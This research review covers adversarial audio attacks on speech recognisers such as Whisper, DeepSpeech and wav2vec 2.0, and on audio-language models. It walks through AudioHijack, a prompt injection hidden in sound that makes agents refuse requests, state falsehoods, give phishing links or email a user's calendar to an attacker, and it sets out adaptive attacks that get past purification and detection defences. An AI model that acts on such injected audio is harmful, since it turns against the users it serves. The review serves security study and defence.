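| Insert "Give me a wrong answer" before the correct transcript | 13 | 92% to 100% success |
| Replace the whole transcript with a chosen sentence | 8, all token by token | 84% to 99.6% success |
| Cause errors of any kind | the same 8 | WER of 100% to 181% |

The researchers tried to replace whole transcripts only in models that write token by token. A prefix can make such a model output the chosen sentence and then the end marker, which ends the transcript regardless of the audio that follows. In a CTC model, a sound mainly affects the output for nearby frames, so a short prefix can add words but can hardly erase later ones. On all six versions of Whisper, the attack meant to cause errors of any kind gave a WER between 96% and 104%. An empty transcript also has a WER of 100%, so these prefixes may have worked largely by making the model output no text.

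CTC also limits how short the prefix can be. The inserted phrase has 22 characters, and wav2vec 2.0 produces about 50 frames a second, so a quarter-second prefix has too few frames. The attack never worked at that length on either version tested. At half a second, or about 25 frames, it succeeded 8% of the time on one version and 90% on the other. Quarter-second prefixes also almost always failed on Whisper, which has no such limit, so the number of frames is not the only obstacle.

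Through a loudspeaker, the average success rates were 91.5% for inserting a phrase and 89.5% for replacing the transcript. These rates are much higher than those of earlier attacks on full sentences in real rooms, but in the indoor tests the loudspeaker was only 10 or 20 centimetres from the recording laptop. In a moving car, the rates fell to between 73% and 83%.

The researchers shaped these prefixes to resemble a phone notification or a car horn. Listeners rated real environmental sounds 4.1 out of 5 for naturalness and the prefixes between 2.4 and 2.9. The prefix closest to the sound it imitated, with an SNR of 25 dB, received the lowest rating. *GhostPrefix* shows that one sound can control the transcript of speech the attacker has never heard, but the sound is audible and somewhat unnatural.

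In one demonstration, a prefix inserted "Give me a wrong answer" before a user's question about the capital of the United States. A voice assistant built on Whisper answered "Albuquerque, New Mexico". Zoom's transcription service, running in the same room, did not transcribe the inserted phrase. *GhostPrefix* takes this as a sign that people would not notice the attack. A simpler explanation is that Zoom uses a different recogniser and the prefix did not transfer to it.

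### Why targeted examples rarely transfer

Raina and colleagues tested transfer by playing the segment made for one size of Whisper to another size. The success rate was zero in all six combinations they tried, although the models have the same design. They suggest this is because the end marker has no real sound, so each model can represent it differently, whereas every model must learn roughly the same sound for a word like "zoo".

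To check this, they compared the marker's position relative to ordinary words in different models' vocabularies. In most pairs of English-only models, it varied more than the positions of ordinary words. In four of the five multilingual pairs tested for transfer, however, it was within the range they had set for ordinary words, and the attack failed there too. Two models may share a sound that silences both, but optimising on only one of them does not select for that sound. When the researchers trained a segment on several English-only models at once, it silenced at most two of them.

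The end marker cannot explain why chosen sentences also transfer poorly. In *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on speech systems, Abdullah and colleagues concluded that white-box attacks are of little use against real services, because an attacker would need either full knowledge of the model or examples that transfer, and could expect neither. Their later study, *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2022), looked for the causes of poor transfer and, according to Xie and colleagues, found that targeted examples are unlikely to transfer between real recognisers. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (2021), Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues also found only limited transfer between DeepSpeech and a newer model that outputs text token by token.

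One explanation for failed transfer is that models differ even when they have the same architecture. Training starts from random parameters, so separately trained copies can have similar accuracy but respond differently to small changes in the input. A perturbation that exploits fine details of one copy may do nothing to another. Longer target sentences are harder to transfer because every token must be transcribed as intended. If each of ten tokens had an 80% chance of this on the new model, independently of the others, the whole sentence would be transcribed as intended only 11% of the time. An untargeted attack succeeds if any of the ten tokens is transcribed wrongly.

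*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) argues that the examples Abdullah and colleagues tested were too closely fitted to DeepSpeech, and that a perturbation's robustness may matter more for transfer than the similarity of the models. It cites Yuan and colleagues' altered songs, which were designed to withstand noise and transferred from Kaldi to the commercial recogniser iFlytek. The two explanations are compatible, because a perturbation that makes a model favour the target text by a wide margin can tolerate a change of model as well as added noise. But a wider margin usually needs a louder perturbation, and the added sound in those songs was clearly audible.

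### What a shared origin explains

The recognisers wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT first learn from large amounts of speech without transcripts (self-supervised pretraining), then learn to transcribe from a smaller labelled set. In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) found that targeted examples do transfer between models of this kind, and they attribute this to the pretraining.

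Xie and colleagues found a weaker, untargeted form of transfer. Perturbations trained on wav2vec 2.0 raised HuBERT's WER from about 2% to as much as 19%, roughly half their effect on wav2vec 2.0 itself. Perturbations trained on HuBERT raised wav2vec 2.0's WER to as much as 12%. Four variants of the attack each left the WER of a small version of Whisper within about 1.5 percentage points of its normal 4%.

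This contrast does not isolate the role of pretraining. As Xie and colleagues note, both wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT also process raw samples and use CTC, while Whisper takes a log-mel spectrogram as input, generates text token by token and was trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed speech. Any of these differences could have prevented the transfer. A better test would compare two models with the same architecture, only one of which had self-supervised pretraining.

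*TransferBreaker* examines attacks on private models derived from public ones. Many organisations take a public model such as Whisper, train it further on their own recordings and keep the result private. The attacker computes an untargeted perturbation on the public model and never queries the private one. In tests with four public models and speech in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, these perturbations raised the private models' average WER from 16.4% to 92.6%. They still worked after up to 1,000 hours of further training.

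The private models inherit the public model's parameters and change them only partly, which probably explains why transfer is so much stronger than between wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. Whisper models of different sizes were trained on similar data but do not share parameters, and the silencing segments did not transfer between them at all. These results suggest that inherited parameters matter more than similar training data, but the comparison is indirect because the studies used different attacks with different goals. Keeping an adapted public model secret offers little protection against an attacker who only wants to ruin the transcript, though *TransferBreaker* does not show that the attacker could also choose the text.

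### Learning from a service's answers

If a service reports how probable it considers a text, an attacker who cannot see the model can still estimate the slope of the loss in a random direction u from two queries:

slope ≈ [ℓ(x + hu, t) − ℓ(x − hu, t)] / 2h

Here h is a small step. A one-second recording has 16,000 samples, and measuring the slope for each one this way would take 32,000 queries. A white-box attacker gets all the slopes from a single backward pass through the network. Measuring slopes along random directions takes fewer queries but gives a rougher gradient. Many services return only the text, which stays the same under most small changes, so the attacker often learns nothing from a query. Other methods don't need the target's gradient. Evolutionary attacks keep the best of many random variants and alter them again, and substitute-model attacks compute the perturbation on a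 local model that behaves like the service.

*SoK* compares the costs of attacks published up to 2020:

| Attack | Access | Goal | Queries | Time | Category of sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Whisper | text output only | chosen text | 1,500 | 4.6 hours | clean |
| Kenansville | none | any error | 15 | seconds | clean |
| Abdullah and colleagues (2019) | text output only | chosen text | 10 | seconds | noise |
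| Carlini and Wagner | white-box | chosen text | 1,000 | not stated | clean |

*Devil's Whisper* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) used a substitute model to attack commercial devices, so it needed only 1,500 queries. The two attacks that need the fewest queries use signal processing instead of gradients. They exploit differences between human hearing and the features that most recognisers compute, so they depend less on the particular model. The Kenansville attack assumes no access to the target, so its 15 queries presumably go to a different recogniser.

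The comparison leaves out success rates, and the label "clean" doesn't measure audibility. *SoK* calls a sound "clean" if people are not supposed to notice the hidden command, and the category includes Carlini and Wagner's perturbations, most of which listeners could hear. The table therefore shows that attacks on unknown services can be affordable, but not that they are as reliable or quiet as white-box attacks.

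### Generality and inaudibility together

A universal perturbation is hard to hide in the audible band because the attacker does not know what speech it will be added to. The added sound will sometimes fall in a pause and stand out, as in Vadillo and Santana's examples. A prefix plays before the speech, so no speech covers it. No universal attack on Whisper has passed a test in which listeners had to say whether they heard anything.

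The perturbations in *TransferBreaker* are closer to inaudible because the attacker knows the recording, although a faint hiss may remain. They work on private models only if those models are related to a public one and the attacker doesn't try to produce a particular transcript.

Ultrasound avoids the conflict because it does not need speech to mask it. The ultrasonic attack VRIFLE worked on thousands of unfamiliar recordings, but it required the recogniser's parameters. Ordinary spoken commands sent by ultrasound do not require those parameters, but they fail when somebody else is talking.

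## Are large speech models harder to fool?

Olivier and Raj found that the original Whisper does not resist computed perturbations, at least when the attacker has the model's parameters. It does cope well with ordinary noise, because its 680,000 hours of training speech came from many speakers, languages and recording conditions.

### Two kinds of robustness

Olivier and Raj used gradient descent to make the correct transcript less likely while holding the perturbation at a fixed signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). The perturbation had about 1/3,000 of the speech's power at 35 dB and 1/10,000 at 40 dB. They also tested white noise as powerful as the speech (0 dB). For comparison, they ran the same tests on a recogniser from the SpeechBrain toolkit trained only on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. The table gives word error rates (WERs) on LibriSpeech for this recogniser and four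 multilingual versions of Whisper.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Unaltered | White noise, 0 dB | Perturbation, 40 dB | Perturbation, 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 165 | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 75.9% |
| Whisper tiny | 39 | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 103% |
| Whisper small | 244 | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 75.4% |
| Whisper medium | 769 | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 49.5% |
| Whisper large | 1,550 | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% |

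SpeechBrain's recogniser and Whisper small are similar in size and in accuracy on unaltered speech. Whisper small made far fewer errors in white noise, but the 35 dB adversarial perturbation damaged both equally. Olivier and Raj therefore distinguish robustness to random disturbances from robustness to the worst disturbance an attacker can find. For Whisper large, the 40 dB perturbation did slightly more damage than white noise with 10,000 times its power.

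Training on more data may not make a speech model much harder to fool. Training reduces the average error over the recordings in a dataset, and even a huge dataset is very unlikely to contain, by chance, the faint pattern that most increases a particular model's error on a particular recording. Training therefore does little to correct the model's response to that pattern.

Larger versions of Whisper resisted adversarial examples better than smaller ones. The multilingual versions were all trained on the same recordings, so the amount of data cannot explain the difference. Part of it may come from the attack, which ran for 200 steps on every model and may have needed more on the larger ones. Even so, a word error rate (WER) of 45% makes a transcript useless for most purposes.

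The targeted attack had to make the model return "OK Google, browse to evil.com". It succeeded on all 17 recordings with SpeechBrain's recogniser, on 13 to 17 with the English-only versions of Whisper, and on 9 to 14 with the multilingual ones. The larger multilingual versions also needed louder perturbations. The average SNR was 26.6 dB for Whisper large and about 40 dB for the English-only versions. Olivier and Raj suggest that learning many languages may help against targeted attacks. They say they counted only successes above 30 dB, but the averages for the medium and large multilingual versions fall below that threshold, so enforcing it would lower their success rates.

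### More abilities, more weak points

A multilingual Whisper model first identifies the language of the audio. Olivier and Raj attacked only this step, with a perturbation at 45 dB and just 30 steps of gradient descent. In Armenian and Lithuanian, which make up little of Whisper's training data, the medium version's WER rose above 100%, and its output was mostly a nonsensical mixture of two languages. In Czech, Danish and Indonesian, the WER could reach 75% or more. In the languages with the most training data, the WER rose less, by 16 to 60 percentage points.

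A single perturbation, computed from 70 sentences and added to new recordings at about 40 dB, raised the word error rate by 20 to 40 points in every language tested. This attack, like the universal segments that silence Whisper or make it translate, exploits a decision that a recogniser with one language and one task does not make.

Whisper's tolerance of ordinary noise can still help indirectly, because it lets a defender add random noise to disrupt the perturbation. When Olivier and Raj did this with the base version, the word error rate under a 35 dB attack fell from 90.3% to 35.6%, but the rate on unaltered speech rose from 3.4% to 9.6%.

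### Rebuilding the speech instead of adding noise

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* describes a 2026 attack that rebuilds the whole recording instead of adding noise to it. WavLM, a neural network, converts the speech into features that represent its sounds. The attack changes these features by up to 10% of their overall size, and a vocoder, a network that generates sound from features, turns them back into audio. The researchers used Whisper small to find changes that made the correct transcript unlikely, which took about 10 seconds of computing per recording.

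The rebuilt speech raised Whisper small's WER from 4.75% to 75.43%. The best attack with added noise raised it slightly more, to 78.84%, but the rebuilt speech was clearly more effective on models that the attacker had not used. It gave a WER of 53% on Whisper large, 40% on HuBERT and 42% on wav2vec 2.0. On versions of Whisper small trained on altered recordings to resist attacks, it gave 67% to 71%, compared with 30% to 39% for the best noise attack. Testing robustness with only added noise can therefore make a model look safer than it is.

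Rebuilding the speech caused few errors by itself. The WER was only 6.6% when the researchers dropped the part of the optimisation that targeted the recogniser. The attack did not rely on high frequencies, since it penalised energy above 6 kHz and became weaker without that penalty.

People who transcribed the altered clips still heard mostly the original words, with a word error rate (WER) of only 5.47%, even though the attack targeted features that represent speech sounds. Ten volunteers heard no difference in 86% of the pairs of original and altered clips, and no distortion in 92% of the altered clips they heard alone. The study gives no matching figures for unaltered clips, so some of the differences and distortion they reported may be false alarms.

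The researchers also played 100 altered recordings of three speakers through a loudspeaker and recorded them with smartphones. The WER was 78.23%, compared with 7.45% for unaltered recordings played the same way. Most perturbations computed for files fail when played through a loudspeaker, but this attack worked even though the researchers did not simulate rooms when optimising it. It may survive because it changes the speech sounds themselves, which playback largely preserves. However, the attack only has to cause errors, which is easier than producing a chosen sentence, and the result comes from a single indoor set-up.

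### The part played by expected words

Language models can help an attacker by predicting speech. Xie and colleagues' attack on live speech uses the transcript so far and a language model's guess at the next words. To measure how much this text helps, they trained the same generator without any text. The table averages their results over four lengths of speech heard before the attack.

| Delay before the perturbation starts | WER without text | WER with text |
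|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 27.9% |
| 0.5 s | 17.1% | 19.2% |
| 1 s | 14.2% | 17.0% |

Text nearly doubled the damage when there was no delay, but it added only two to three percentage points at the delays of half a second or more that the system needs in practice.

Context might also protect a recogniser. Xie and colleagues found that their perturbations hardly affected Whisper, and they suggest that its decoder can use the surrounding words to override a short stretch of damaged sound. But they had computed the perturbations for other models. Olivier and Raj computed theirs for Whisper itself and raised the small version's WER to 61.5% with a perturbation 20 dB quieter than Xie and colleagues', although it covered the whole recording instead of three seconds. Xie and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence that their perturbations transfer poorly than that Whisper is resistant.

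A recogniser's reliance on context can also help an attacker. In Olivier and Raj's targeted attack, the first token was unusually hard to force, possibly because earlier words make later ones more likely.

### When the model can act on what it hears

Some audio-language models, which take sound directly as input, can also search the web, download files or send email. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026, examines AudioHijack, an attack in which an outsider alters the sound that such a model receives.

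Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a recording from a website. An attacker has altered the recording but can neither see nor change the user's request. The altered sound makes the model produce text the attacker chose, such as a false statement or a command to send an email, and the model may then act on that text as if the user had asked for it. This is a form of prompt injection, in which material a model is supposed to analyse controls its behaviour.

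The researchers regard this as a different problem from changing a transcription for three reasons. The attacker has to steer an open-ended reply rather than change the model's output from one label to another. The attacker controls only part of the input. The same sound also has to work with many possible requests while remaining hard to notice.

The contrast in the first reason is overstated, because Carlini and Wagner also forced whole sentences, and AudioHijack also minimises the loss of a chosen text. It matters more that the attacker doesn't know what the user will request. On Mistral's Voxtral Mini, recordings optimised for one request worked with only 18% to 65% of new requests, depending on the behaviour, while recordings optimised for many requests worked with at least 77%. The consequences also differ, because a large speech model can act on its own, while a false transcript does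 harm only if someone or something acts on it.

The researchers tested 13 models with publicly available parameters. For five kinds of misbehaviour, such as refusing the request or giving the user a phishing link, the average success rate on new requests was between 84% and 94%. They tested tool misuse on only three models, and both the lowest and highest averages in the widely quoted range of 79% to 96% come from those tests. The lowest, 79%, was for making a model read the user's calendar and email its contents to the attacker. Voxtral Mini did this in only 59% of attempts, because it often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

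SpeechGPT was much harder to control, with attack success rates of 15% to 42%. It converts sound into a sequence of codes from a set of only 1,000, while two other models that use codes have more than 16,300. The researchers think the small set leaves the attacker fewer ways to influence the model. This is plausible, but the models also differ in other ways.

The attack was less effective in longer recordings. With 15 seconds of audio altered, its success rate on the small model Gemma-3n fell from 97% in a one-minute clip to 58% in a ten-minute one. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip raised the rate to 89%. No test used a recording as long as a typical podcast.

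### A perturbation that resembles an echo

AudioHijack filters short stretches of the recording so that the change resembles the echo of a room. An echo follows the rhythm and pitch of the original sound, so people may accept it as part of the recording, whereas they would notice a hiss.

AudioHijack's altered speech recordings had an average SNR of 29 dB, compared with 22 dB for the better of two attacks that added noise. The comparison favours AudioHijack because the researchers measured its perturbation against a copy of the recording that already had an echo, so the figure leaves out the echo, which may be the most audible change. They did no listening test, so the word "imperceptible" in the title is based on automatic scores.

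The Rzeczpospolita article *Naukowcy alarmują. Niesłyszalne polecenia mogą manipulować sztuczną inteligencją* describes malicious frequencies that the human ear cannot register, which would mean ultrasound, but AudioHijack uses ordinary audible frequencies. A Futurism article raises the possibility that a background video could take over a nearby smart speaker, but the researchers fed altered files directly to the models and did not test speakers or phones.

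### Tests on Microsoft and Mistral agents

The attack requires a model's parameters, or weights. Microsoft and Mistral publish the weights of some models that they also offer as online services, so the researchers computed adversarial recordings on local copies and sent them to three of these services. For each misbehaviour, they used 50 cases that had already succeeded locally, so the success rates are higher than they would be for randomly selected cases.

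| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Microsoft) | Voxtral Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims it cannot hear the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Gives a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopts a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The researchers attacked Voxtral Small with recordings computed on Voxtral Mini, which processes sound with the same network but passes the result to a different language model. The attacks succeeded less often, especially for links, where every character has to be right. They say that attacks still don't transfer well enough between unrelated model families, and they did not attack any service whose model family is entirely private.

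The researchers reported the weaknesses to Mistral and Microsoft. According to Futurism, citing IEEE Spectrum, Mistral did not respond to a request for comment. Microsoft welcomed the research but said that the tests involved direct interactions with the model, and that developers can add further protections in their applications. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not test complete products. Voxtral Mini's requests for confirmation suggest that such protections could help, but nobody has measured by how much.

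### Warnings and detectors

The researchers first tried defences designed for written prompt injection, warning Voxtral Mini about hidden instructions and showing it examples. This lowered the attack's success rate by less than 7 percentage points for most misbehaviours, and by more for refusals and phishing links. Infobae's *Asistentes de voz y chatbots pueden ser manipulados con sonidos invisibles* (2026) gives 7% as the effect of the defences in general, but the figure applies only to this warning.

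Asking the model to check whether its reply matched the user's request caught 28% of attacks, with false alarms on 4% of normal replies. This check almost never caught replies in which the model falsely claimed to hear nothing, because they look like honest answers to the request.

Another detector uses the model's attention weights, which show how much each part of the input contributes to the next piece of output. Altered recordings drew attention away from the user's request. A simple classifier trained on this difference caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. When the researchers tried to evade the detector by making the recordings draw away less attention, it caught only 69% of attacks, and the attacks' success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points. The detector needs access to the model's internal values, so developers who use a model through an online service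 usually cannot run it.

### Use outside research

There is no documented case of anyone using AudioHijack against real users. *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incidents and hazards monitor, describes a demonstration by researchers. Doug Szajda, a computer scientist at the University of Richmond, says that attempts to trick commercial voice products in general are still mainly proofs of concept.

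The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none have occurred. A victim would see a wrong transcript or an odd reply, which these systems also produce without an attack, and would have little reason to suspect a recording that sounds normal.

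## Can the perturbation be removed or detected?

Playback and compression defeat many faint perturbations but leave the speech intelligible, so a defender can try to disrupt an attack by deliberately altering the recording. In an example from *WaveGuard*, the speaker says "I'm sure I don't know what you're talking about", but Carlini and Wagner's method makes DeepSpeech transcribe this as "browse to evil dot com". After the researchers coarsely rounded the audio samples, DeepSpeech transcribed the original sentence correctly except for the word "you're".

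A defender can apply such a change to every recording and transcribe only the result, hoping to remove any perturbation, or transcribe the recording before and after the change and treat a large difference between the transcripts as a sign of an attack. Neither method helps against a spoken command sent by ultrasound, because it reaches the recogniser as real speech. Defending against these commands requires the ultrasound detectors described earlier.

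Most of these defences work well against attackers who don't know about them. The harder test is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and computes a perturbation that gets past it.

### Rounding, resampling and smoothing

The simplest defences are standard operations in audio processing. Quantisation rounds every sample to a multiple of a fixed number, which erases changes too small to affect the rounding. Downsampling discards some samples, and with them the highest frequencies, and interpolation then restores the original rate. A low-pass filter also removes high frequencies. Smoothing replaces each sample with the average or median of its neighbours. *aaeCAPTCHA* (2022) notes that several studies have also proposed MP3 compression.

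Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, tested three of these operations on DeepSpeech. They attacked 50 audiobook recordings with Carlini and Wagner's method, first in its ordinary form and then in versions adapted to each defence. The error figures in the table compare the transcript with what the speaker said, and a figure below 1 means the operation reduced the errors.

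| Operation | Errors on normal speech, multiplied by | Errors on altered speech, multiplied by | Success of adaptive attack | Peak level of adaptive perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | – | −36 dB (ordinary attack) |
| Downsampling to 8 kHz | 3.87 | 0.40 | 92% | −21 dB |
| Rounding to multiples of 256 | 1.13 | 0.28 | 98% | −11 dB |
| Median smoothing | 1.18 | 0.34 | 98% | −24 dB |

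Rounding and smoothing removed about two-thirds of the errors the ordinary attack caused and did little harm to normal speech. On a second set of recordings, from Common Voice, they removed only about a quarter of the errors.

The adaptive attacks were simple. Against rounding, Yang and colleagues allowed only perturbations that were multiples of 256. A sample of 1,000 rounds to 1,024, and adding 256 to the sample makes it round to 1,280, so rounding preserves the whole change. Against downsampling, they altered only the samples that the defence keeps. Against median smoothing, they applied each gradient to whichever sample was the median.

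Yang and colleagues describe the resulting loudness as reasonable and mostly within the range of −15 to −45 dB that people tolerate. The perturbation needed to get past rounding is outside this range. It is 25 dB louder than in the ordinary attack, or about 18 times the amplitude, and would be easy to hear. The attack still succeeded against these defences, but it had to be louder.

In *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested simple operations on a recogniser of single spoken digits. They tried two kinds of smoothing, downsampling and two kinds of filter against an adaptive attack of 100 steps. The model recognised 1% of the altered clips correctly with each operation, the same as with no defence.

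### Purification with a diffusion model

Wu and colleagues proposed a more elaborate defence, AudioPure, which tries to replace the altered recording with a clean one. It uses a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to generate sound by removing noise from it. The model has learned only from normal speech, so the defender does not need examples of attacks and does not have to retrain the recogniser. AudioPure works as follows:

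1. Add random noise to the recording. If the loudest possible sample is 1, a single small step might turn x into √0.9999 · x + 0.01 · z, where z is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. In a 16-bit file, the added noise would have a standard deviation of about 330 units. In the main tests, the attacker could change each sample by at most 66 units, so this noise would bury the perturbation.
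2. Give the noisy waveform to the network, which estimates the noise in it.
3. Subtract the estimated noise. If the first stage added noise in several steps, AudioPure removes it in the same number of steps, adding a little fresh noise between them.
4. Pass the result to the recogniser.

The defence works because the network cannot separate the perturbation from the added noise that covers it, and instead fills in what normal speech would probably contain. If the network estimated the added noise perfectly, subtracting it would restore the altered recording, including the perturbation.

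Wu and colleagues tested AudioPure on clips of the spoken digits zero to nine. With three steps of noise, accuracy on unaltered clips fell from 100% to 97%. Under an adaptive attack of 100 steps, accuracy was 84%, compared with 71% for a model trained on adversarial examples. To make the attack strong, the researchers computed its gradients through the whole purification process. They also averaged the gradients over repeated draws of the random noise, but this made little difference.

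Masking a louder perturbation takes more noise, which also masks more of the speech. The table shows accuracy under a shorter attack of ten steps.

| Largest change to a sample (16-bit units) | 1 step of noise | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 94% | 89% | 84% | 67% |
| 131 | 76% | 86% | 83% | 66% |
| 262 | 27% | 85% | 84% | 68% |
| 524 | 0% | 53% | 69% | 63% |

At the default of three steps, the attacker had to raise the perturbation's amplitude from 66 to 524 units, about eight times as high, to bring accuracy down to 53%. A perturbation of that size is usually audible.

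These figures cover only the attacks that the researchers tried, and a better attack could do more damage. Wu and colleagues also calculated a guarantee that holds for any attack of limited energy. For this they used a version of the defence that adds far more noise and takes a vote over many noisy copies. For perturbations with about as much energy as those in one of their main tests, the guarantee covered 40% of clips, whereas 84% had survived the actual attack.

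Results on single digits do not carry over directly to full sentences. As with transfer, the more words that have to come out right, the less likely they all will. This makes a fully correct transcript harder to recover, but it also makes a targeted attack harder, because purification needs to disrupt only one word of the target. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) mentions a later system, WavePurifier, that extends the method to longer utterances by purifying in a hierarchy of stages. It also notes that most diffusion-based defences purify every recording equally, although a heavily altered clip needs more purification than a normal one.

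### How much of the protection comes from the noise?

The most detailed recent tests of AudioPure come from speaker verification, which checks who is speaking rather than what is said. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a system is set to wrongly accept impostors and wrongly reject genuine speakers equally often. An attack raised it from 1.25% to 69.35%, and AudioPure with one step of noise lowered it to 3.85%. Adding the noise but skipping the network that removes it gave a rate of 4.05% and made the defence about ten times faster.

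They concluded that the noise provides most of the protection. Their own adaptive attacks complicate this conclusion:

| Defence | Error rate, no attack | Error rate, ordinary attack | Error rate, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 69.35% | – |
| Random noise only | 2.95% | 3.80% | 41.60% |
| AudioPure (noise, then removal) | 2.90% | 3.85% | 10.40% |
| Learned noise, added directly | 4.30% | 6.70% | 53.30% |
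| Learned noise, two diffusion-style steps | 2.40% | 4.10% | 9.35% |

Adding noise alone worked as well as AudioPure against an attacker who did not know about the defense, but far worse against one who did, so removing the noise seems to matter. Removal may erase more of the perturbation, or it may only make the gradients harder for the attacker to follow, in which case a better attack would close the gap. In Wu and colleagues' tests on digits, AudioPure held up even against an attack that used full gradients, which supports the first explanation.

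The last two rows are Bai and colleagues' own method, in which a network tailors noise to each recording. One version only adds the noise, while the other also scales down the recording, as a diffusion model does. All these tests used the same cap on the perturbation, so the figures measure how often the adaptive attack succeeded, but not how much louder the perturbation would have to be to defeat the better defences completely.

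To test whether purification harms normal transcripts, Bai and colleagues had a large version of Whisper transcribe 1,000 unaltered audiobook recordings. The word error rate (WER) was 3.88% without purification and 3.20% after AudioPure. The small improvement may be due to chance, but there was no sign that purification made the transcripts worse, even though the purified clips scored only 1.3 for sound quality on PESQ. Purification did make transcripts worse for recordings from YouTube videos that had been altered to fool speaker verification. Whisper's transcripts of these differed from its transcripts of the originals by 4.69% before purification and 8.64% after it.

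Smaller recognisers tolerate noise less well. When Olivier and Raj protected the base version of Whisper with random noise, its WER on normal speech nearly tripled. They did not test this defence against an attacker who knew about the noise.

Purification can also help an attacker. Some people add perturbations to their own recordings so that voice-cloning software cannot imitate them. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *De-AntiFake* that existing purifiers remove much of this protection but also distort the features that make a voice recognisable. Using few diffusion steps leaves part of the perturbation in place, while using many makes different voices start to resemble one another. Fan and colleagues therefore added a second network that uses the sequence of speech sounds to repair the purified speech. They report that effective protection was hard to compute even with full knowledge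 of their purifier. Their repair step cannot simply be used to defend a speech recogniser, because it needs a transcript, which is what the recogniser is supposed to produce.

### Comparing transcripts before and after

*WaveGuard* uses transformations for detection. It transcribes a recording x and its transformed version g(x), and raises an alarm if

d(C(x), C(g(x))) > threshold

Here C is the recogniser, and d is the number of character edits needed to turn one transcript into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. The transformation can expose an attack without recovering the original sentence. In one test, a recording altered to survive room echoes produced "hey google cancel my medical appointment". After rounding, the transcript was "hey de laggle cancel my medical appointment". This is still mostly the attacker's text, but it is different enough to be suspicious.

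The researchers compared rounding, downsampling and filtering with two transformations that rebuild the sound from a compact description of speech. The first converts the recording into a mel spectrogram with 80 bands, then back into a waveform. The spectrogram does not record the phase of each frequency, so software has to estimate it, and the new waveform differs from the original in many details. The second, linear predictive coding (LPC), describes how the vocal tract filters sound and then applies this filter to random noise.

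Each transformation was tested on 100 pairs of normal and altered recordings per attack. All five detected targeted attacks, including the echo-resistant one, with 95% to 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 83% and 92% against a universal perturbation designed to cause errors of any kind. Such an attack often leaves the transcript closer to the original, which makes it harder to detect. The main drawback is that every recording must be transcribed twice, though the two transcriptions can run in parallel.

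The adaptive attacker has to make both transcripts match the target text t:

minimise c · |δ|² + ℓ(x + δ, t) + ℓ(g(x + δ), t) such that the peak of δ ≤ ε

When a transformation had no useful gradient, the researchers either ignored it when computing the gradient or wrote a smooth version of it. The table gives their results on DeepSpeech. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing.

| Transformation | Accuracy, ordinary attack | Accuracy, adaptive attack | Peak of δ (16-bit units) | Level of δ |
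|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 81 | −45 dB |
| Filtering | 99.5% | 50% | 92 | −44 dB |
| Rounding to 6 bits | 98.5% | 50% | 215 | −37 dB |
| Downsampling to 6 kHz | 100% | 50% | 342 | −33 dB |
| Mel spectrogram, cap of 500 | 100% | 95.5% | 500 | −29 dB |
| Mel spectrogram, cap of 4,000 | 100% | 50% | 2,461 | −15 dB |
| LPC, cap of 500 | 100% | 86% | 500 | −29 dB |
| LPC, cap of 4,000 | 100% | 50% | 2,167 | −17 dB |

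Filtering offered almost no protection. It turned down the lowest and highest frequencies of each recording, but the attacker needed only about 1 dB more to get past the detector. This agrees with earlier evidence that attacks do not depend on high frequencies.

Yang and colleagues' adaptive attack on rounding made the perturbation 25 dB louder, while this one made it only about 9 dB louder, even though the rounding was coarser. Yang and colleagues had added whole rounding steps, but the later attack could push a sample just across the boundary between two steps. With 6 bits, the steps are 1,024 units apart, so a sample of 1,400 rounds to 1,024, but adding 137 units makes it round to 2,048. The loudness reached in any adaptive test is therefore only an upper limit on what an attacker needs.

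The same caution applies to the two stronger transformations. The researchers defeated the mel-spectrogram detector only with perturbations about 30 times the amplitude needed without a defence, which would be clearly audible. This is the best result for any detector in this comparison. But their attack limited only the peak of the perturbation, and they did not try masking, which might hide some of the extra sound, or an untargeted attack, which only has to make the two transcripts wrong and similar.

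### Transcribing only part of the recording

Yang and colleagues proposed a detector, the temporal-dependency test, that leaves the audio unchanged. It transcribes the first part of a recording, usually half, and compares the result with the beginning of the full recording's transcript. In a normal recording the two should agree, apart from a word at the cut. For "then good bye said the rats and they went home", the first half gave "then good bye said the raps". A targeted perturbation works as a whole, so it tends to fail when cut. When the same recording was altered to produce "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", its first half gave "he goes cancer".

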